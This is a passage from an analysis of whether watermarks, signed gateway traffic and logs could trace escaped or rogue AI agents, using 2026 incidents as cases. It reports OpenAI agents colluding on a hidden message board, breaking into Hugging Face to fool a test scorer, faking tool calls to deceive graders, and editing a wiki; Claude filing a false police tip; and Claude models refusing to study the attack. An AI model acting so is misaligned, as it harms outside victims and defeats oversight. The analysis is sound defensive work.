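Weight watermarks suit developers better because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they protect the developer's property and users need not notice them. But the developer holds the key, and a dishonest one could falsely claim to have found its mark in a competitor's model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a neutral platform register keys in advance. Giving an outside body access to the test would help with another conflict of interest, since a developer may not be eager to look for proof that its own model has escaped.

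### "An AI wrote this"

The least specific positive result indicates only that some AI wrote a text. This is weak evidence of an escape, because a great many innocent texts online would give the same result.

In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a commercial detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive. The detector classed about half of the newest ones as AI-generated. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues estimated the share of AI-assisted text in whole collections of documents instead of judging each document separately. Their estimates for late 2024 were up to 24% in corporate press releases and about 18% in consumer complaints about financial companies. I trust their method more because it doesn't depend on classifying each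 document correctly, but the figures are two years old and cover narrower kinds of writing.

Suppose half of all texts are AI-written and one in 10 million comes from an escaped copy of a model. A perfect AI detector would rule out the human half, so a positive result would only double the chance that a text came from the copy, to one in 5 million.

Identifying which model wrote a text is more useful than detecting only that an AI wrote it, but few of the matches would come from an escaped copy. If the model wrote one in 50 of the texts searched and its escaped copy wrote one in 10 million, then even a method that identified the model perfectly would return only one text from the escaped copy in every 200,000 matches.

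### A billion texts a day

Real tests also make mistakes, and when the texts an investigator is looking for are rare, false positives can far outnumber true ones. Suppose people and machines post a billion texts a day, and an escaped copy of an unreleased model writes 100 of them. The developer tests every text for a weight watermark, with the 92.5% detection rate and 1% false positive rate that te Lintelo and colleagues reported. The test flags about 92 of the copy's texts and about 10 million others.

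A flagged text then has about a 1 in 108,000 chance of coming from the copy. If each review took a minute, the developer would need roughly 21,000 people working eight-hour days to check every flagged text.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. At about $z = 5.6$, an ideal test would flag one unmarked text in 100 million, or ten a day. Marked texts of 300 tokens scored about 5.5 on average, so the test might still catch around half of the copy's texts. That would give fifty true alarms for every ten false ones, which would be an excellent result.

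It is hard to know whether the test really has such a low error rate. The calculation assumes that the scores of innocent texts follow a normal curve far into its tail. Te Lintelo and colleagues found a discrepancy much closer to the center, where a threshold meant to flag 1% of texts flagged 4.7% of human ones. To confirm a rate of one in 100 million, a developer would have to test hundreds of millions of texts known to be unmarked.

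### Ten texts from each account

Pooling several texts from one account is a better way to reduce false alarms. Suppose the investigator tests ten texts per account and acts only if at least eight are positive. If the test flags each text independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

For an account run by the escaped copy, $p = 0.925$ and the result is about 97%. For an innocent account, $p = 0.01$ and the result is about 4 in $10^{15}$. If the billion texts came from 100 million accounts with ten texts each, the investigator would catch nearly all of the copy's ten accounts and wrongly accuse someone about once every 6,000 years.

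That last figure is far too optimistic, because one person's texts resemble each other. The watermark uses the same list of green words throughout, so someone who writes every day about a subject whose vocabulary happens to be on the list may score highly every time. Form letters, product listings and translations from one language could have the same effect.

Even a very small share of such people can make the test unreliable. Suppose one account in 10,000 has a style that triggers the test 60% of the time. The overall false positive rate would hardly change, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem. But each of these accounts would have a 17% chance of getting at least eight flags out of ten. Among 100 million accounts, that would produce about 1,700 false accusations, compared with ten real cases.

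The developer could estimate this error with decoy keys, which are secret seeds it never used to mark anything. It could run the same test with a thousand of them and count how many accounts got eight flags. Every such account would be a false alarm. The investigator could also choose texts on different subjects, so that flags caused by one favourite topic aren't counted as separate evidence.

Missed detections also cluster, because a copy that has another model paraphrase one message will probably do so for all of them. Paraphrasing cut detection of this watermark to between 35% and 57%, and at those rates only 0.5% to 12% of the copy's accounts would get eight flags. Requiring only three flags would catch 74% of the copy's accounts even at the 35% rate, but it would also flag about 11,000 innocent accounts a day, before allowing for any similarity between one person's texts.

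Ten accounts with one message each would defeat the method unless something else linked them.

### When customers' text carries the same mark

The discussion so far covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. Most models have customers, and if the official service uses the same marked weights, the text customers generate with it matches too.

Suppose the service writes 50 million of the day's billion texts for its customers. The test would correctly flag about 46 million of them, and a test that recognised the model better would flag more. Neither a stricter threshold nor pooling can separate these texts from the copy's 100, because the same model wrote both. A customer who posts ten unedited texts has the same 97% chance as the copy of getting at least eight flags.

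Sampler watermarks have the same limitation in detecting covert collusion. Agents that fix prices through an ordinary API account produce text with the same watermark as agents that compete honestly. Liu and colleagues say more generally that text watermarks establish where content came from but don't directly detect misuse.

A positive result could even count slightly in an agent's favour. The Next Web observes that Claude's mark detects honest users' text but misses that of deliberate evaders. Suppose 90% of ordinary AI text keeps its mark, but only 40% of text from agents with something to hide does, because they often remove it. Finding the mark would then cut the odds of misconduct by more than half. This depends on covert agents removing the mark, which many may not bother to do.

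The model may also have contributed little to a text. Anthropic calls a positive result "not fully conclusive", because Claude may only have translated or summarised someone else's work, and people may have changed the text afterwards. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, an American law firm, concludes that such a mark is a "compliance artifact, not a provenance tool". That seems too harsh for a long, unedited document, where the mark can show with great confidence that the model was involved, but it is a fair warning against treating a match as proof of wrongdoing.

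### A weight watermark without a sampler watermark

Text that has a developer's weight watermark but not its sampler watermark might come from an unofficial copy. Neither the law nor the code requires developers to use both marks, and the marks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have described would serve only as sampler watermarks.

The more often official text loses its sampler mark, the less a missing mark reveals. In OpenAI's results for textGrain, the detector found the mark in 92% of 400-token texts. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut this to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

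A sampler test with a 1% false positive rate finds no sampler mark in 99% of an unofficial copy's texts. Dividing 99% by the share of official texts with no detectable sampler mark gives the factor by which a missing mark raises the odds that a text came from an unofficial copy. This calculation assumes that people edit both kinds of text equally and that the weight mark is equally easy to find in both.

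| Words replaced | Official texts with no detectable sampler mark | The odds rise by a factor of | Chance that ten official texts all lack the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12 | 1 in 93 billion |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 25% | 83% | 1.2 | 16% |

Even without editing, a single text is weak evidence. Of the 50 million official texts a day, about 3.7 million would show the weight mark and no sampler mark, compared with about 92 from the escaped copy. Ten texts are much better evidence if nobody has edited them. But if a million customers each published ten texts after changing a quarter of the words, about 155,000 of those customers would have no detectable sampler mark in any of their ten. The figures for ten texts depend on the errors being independent, which is doubtful when one person edits all ten in the same way.

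Those customers would then look like escaped copies if their text still carried the weight mark, which may well survive ordinary editing. With a fixed green list, changing a word mostly doesn't affect the test for the words after it. Replacing a quarter of the words might lower the weight mark's score by about a quarter, from 5.5 to a little over 4. The loss could be larger, because in the scheme of te Lintelo and colleagues an edit can also change which experts the router selects later on. Still, a diligent human editor could easily produce the combination that is supposed to reveal an escape.

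Official text may also never have had a sampler mark. OpenAI's API customers have to turn the mark on, and ChatGPT doesn't add it by default outside the EU, so its absence from a text by an OpenAI model means almost nothing. The test works better for Anthropic's models because Anthropic marks text worldwide, but an investigator would still have to rule out text from before the model had a mark and text from certain older models used with unusual sampling settings. Text from an employee's experiment on an internal server might also lack the mark.

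An unofficial copy's text can also end up with the official mark. If a customer used the official service to translate an escaped copy's post, the translation would look like ordinary official output.

The two-mark test can't detect an agent that has left its sandbox but still runs on the developer's servers, or agents that collude through ordinary accounts, because their text carries both marks.

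## What provenance would have added in the incidents of 2026

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 involved escaped agents rather than copied weights. This should be the easier case for provenance, because the developer still runs the sampler and keeps the logs. Even so, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and thousands of edits that OpenAI agents made to a public wiki from May onwards went unnoticed until late August.

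### Two months of warnings

The July attack grew out of a habit that OpenAI's agents had picked up in training. They worked in sandboxes but could fetch software from an internal package store, where they found they could also leave notes for each other. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first request appeared on 12 May, when an agent missing a file for its task asked whether anyone could upload it.

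OpenAI's staff came across the agents' activity several times before they understood what it had led to.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
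| 5 July | After agents had overloaded the store, responders found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator-level access | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |

OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The rebuild erased the old messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new board.

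Those agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

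### Nine days to find the culprit

The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July and lost their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring gave the first sign of the attack. Other tools also produced signals, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that nobody combined them while the attack was under way.

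When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it had already worked out that the intruder was an "autonomous AI agent system", as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face established this coarsest level of provenance by studying what the intruder did, but it did not know whose system it was. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, TIME, 2026) says that Hugging Face had reported the attack to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

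On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while following up its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the account on the outside service. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

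Three ordinary identifiers therefore settled the question: a set of credentials, a network name and an account. Each company had part of the evidence in its own records. If Hugging Face had circulated those identifiers to the large AI developers on 16 July, and each developer had searched its logs for them, OpenAI might have recognised its agents up to four days sooner. It is less clear whether Hugging Face could on its own have identified OpenAI, because OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face found the network name.

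A text watermark would have been almost useless to Hugging Face, because the agents left many commands on its systems but very little prose. METR gives one exception, a proposed code change that an agent submitted with an innocent-looking title, description and summary, which total 12 words, or perhaps 20 tokens. Even with a full bit of entropy per token, a Gumbel watermark would raise the text's expected score only about two standard deviations above chance.

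Hugging Face had far more actions to examine. It recovered about 17,600 from logs the agent had left on a rented code sandbox, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which quotes the company's own account. In principle, that is more than enough to detect a watermark in the agents' choices. But *AgentMark* and TRACE assume that an agent picks from a list of possible actions, and these agents mostly wrote their own commands. OpenAI would also have had to add such a watermark in its tests and give someone the key.

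### Could people read the messages?

The messages were in clipped English. The first one on the main board read `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The agent was requesting ideas for a task that looked impossible because no other part of the target program used the data that the flaw affected. It put "zz" at the front so that the message would appear near the top in the agents' usual tool, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

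METR counted about 63,000 such messages and found many of them hard to follow out of context. Other agents often understood them at once, possibly because the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The agents also exchanged nearly 6,000 files, split into more than a million fragments. The fragments look like gibberish, but most used a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, and METR decoded about three-quarters of the files.

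An overseer therefore didn't need a test for private codes. The agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. Their collusion stayed covert because nobody with the authority to stop it was reading the board.

### Tying messages to agents

The agents had chosen their own names on the board, and METR was unsure at first whether each name belonged to a single agent. To find out who had written each message, METR compared the board with the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. In a random sample of 100 messages, it found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the probable author of six more.

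This worked only because OpenAI eventually supplied a nearly complete set of about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had started with about 285 that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI used those transcripts to trace about 300 messages concerning the attack, it could identify the author of only a quarter of the messages. An outside investigator who could not check whether the records were complete might have mistaken the smaller set for the full one.

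Provenance is evidently useful to colluding agents too, since they need to know whose instructions to follow. On 13 July one of the agents accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Another agent then set up cryptographic signatures. At least 19 agents published keys, and the board contained 429 signed messages by the end of that day. The signatures let an agent check that an order to start or stop came from the same key holder as before, though at least one agent seems to have obeyed a signed message without checking it.

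### Altered records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent faked tool calls. The transcript showed one command while a different one ran, or showed output that the command had not produced. The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

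OpenAI writes that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts that METR received. Signing the logs would not have helped, because these entries were false when they were written. An investigator needs a second record to detect them, from a place the agent can't reach, such as the network or the machine that received the command.

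METR found no case in which an agent had successfully rewritten its earlier history, but ordinary faults left the record incomplete. Container restarts erased the records of an estimated 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, and METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the transcripts didn't include them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained access that might have let them edit it, though METR thinks they are unlikely to have made any important changes.

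The amount of material was a bigger obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis to get through them in six days. The analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and warned that it might have misled the investigators without their noticing. Knowing which model had misbehaved therefore gave investigators a reason to have a different model check the results. According to noze, the Claude models that Hugging Face used for its analysis refused to study the attack because they treated studying an attack like launching one.

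### Marking, logging or looking?

The main failures inside OpenAI were in monitoring and then in acting on what people saw. Marking the text would have made no difference there, because every agent on the board was OpenAI's own.

The logs were good enough to reconstruct most of what had happened. Their one real weakness was that many of the agents logged in to the package store with the same credential in May and June. A separate credential for each agent would have made it much easier to notice that supposedly isolated runs were reading each other's files. But it would not have stopped the agents, who had another board two days after OpenAI took the shared credential away from new research work on 5 and 6 July.

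Someone who read that board early would have had time to intervene. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first successful theft of data from Hugging Face came about two days later. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which monitors agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate with hindsight, but the timing makes it plausible. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models undergoing evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

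An alert is only useful if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the responders let the test continue even though they had already found the message board and linked it to the right test. More precise provenance would have added little to what they knew.

Forlini (2026) also concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

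### The German wiki

People outside the developer can't read the agents' reasoning or the developer's logs, and the law may not entitle them to hear about an incident. Booth points out that the new laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on DseWiki, a German programming wiki. The agents appear to have coordinated there in May and June. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026), relaying Reuters, says they used the wiki to share answers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI later acknowledged its agents had used the wiki to coordinate.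 Nolan and Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) report that the episode stayed secret for weeks.

A text watermark could have helped more in this incident than in any of the others. A single short edit would reveal nothing, but the owner had thousands to pool. If each edit contained ten new tokens with only a tenth of a bit of entropy each, a Gumbel watermark would still raise the expected score over 15,000 edits to about 17 standard deviations above chance. The tester would have to leave out repeated phrases, but the margin would be large enough to allow that.

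In practice, the edits probably carried no watermark for the owner to detect. They were made before the EU's marking duty began, and OpenAI's description of its watermark doesn't mention research models. The owner would also have needed OpenAI's approval to use the detector. A positive result would have pointed to an OpenAI model but not to OpenAI's own tests, since a customer might have been running the agents. The owner would still have known to contact OpenAI, which could then have searched its logs.

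The owner could have noticed the problem without a detector. The 15,000 edits over two months averaged about 250 a day, a lot for an obscure wiki. A limit on edits from new visitors would have slowed the agents regardless of who sent them.

### Signing at the gateway

A signed identifier would have shown directly who the operator was. The developer can add the signature at the gateway through which its agents reach the internet, so that a misbehaving agent can't easily leave it off.

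OpenAI had a suitable gateway, a service that gave some research agents controlled access to the web. On 26 May, agents used it to write to Hugging Face with other people's login tokens, which had become public. If the gateway had signed its traffic, Hugging Face could have seen that requests from OpenAI's research network were using other people's accounts. That would have been a clear warning more than six weeks before the July break-in. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two episodes were connected, but a complaint from Hugging Face in May might have led OpenAI to examine its agents' activity more closely. If the wiki edits went through the same gateway, the wiki's owner could have used the signature to identify OpenAI from the first edit.

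Signing would have been much less useful in July, when the agents got around OpenAI's network controls and sent requests through other companies' services. Their traffic would have arrived unsigned or under someone else's name. They also stole a signing key from the package store and forged administrator credentials that the store accepted. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the leftover key and used it again. A signature made with a stolen key would have misled investigators about who was acting, so a developer has to keep its gateway's keys out of its agents' reach.

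### A false tip to the police

Agents from developers other than OpenAI also reached outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases of Claude acting on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

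In one incident, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Anthropic lets police forces apply to use its detector, but an officer has little reason to test a message that looks like spam. A tip may also be too short for a reliable result. Even a clear match would most likely have suggested a prankster with a Claude account. But with a signature from Anthropic's test network, the police would have known that same day which company to call. Anthropic could have found the problem sooner still by checking what its test agents were submitting to outside websites.

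The fake identities that a Claude model created in another incident would be harder for a site owner to catch. A name and an email address contain too little text to hold a watermark. A gateway signature would show that the visitor was an AI company's agent, whatever name it gave. Without that signature, the site would have to ask every new user to prove that a real person was behind the account, and many legitimate visitors would object.

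Attribution was easiest when the text happened to reach the developer. Booth recounts that Anthropic learned of unauthorised access by an internal copy of its Mythos model when the model emailed one of the company's researchers.

### What each carrier would have changed

The table gives my estimate of the most each carrier could have contributed if the developer had used it and somebody had checked it.

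| Carrier | Hugging Face | German wiki | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Almost nothing, because the agents left so little prose there | Identifies the model once someone pools enough edits | Weak on a short text, and doesn't show who ran the model |
| Requests signed at the gateway | A warning in May, but little help in July | Names OpenAI from the first edit, if the agents used the gateway | Names Anthropic the same day |
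| A separate credential for each agent | Shows earlier that isolated runs were sharing files, and speeds up tracing | Helps OpenAI find the runs involved | Helps Anthropic find the run involved |
| Logs that the developer reviews or compares with the victim's | Up to four days saved on attribution; live review might have prevented the attack | Up to three months saved | About two months saved |

The table omits weight watermarks because they would have added little to a sampler watermark while the developer was still running the model.

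### No confirmed self-exfiltration

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of self-exfiltration. OpenAI's list of what its agents took from Hugging Face and other services includes credentials, private code, test data and some internal data, but no model weights. METR's investigation did not cover how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems. In October, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical.

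The agents reached sensitive parts of OpenAI's network. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If they had used this access to copy a model out of the network, anyone the copy harmed would have had only their own records and any watermark or fingerprint in its weights to trace it.

OpenAI also had some difficulty accounting for the official copies of its model. By 23 July it had reportedly locked away the weights of the model family mainly responsible, but it then found another version that was receiving a little traffic and shut that down on 29 July.
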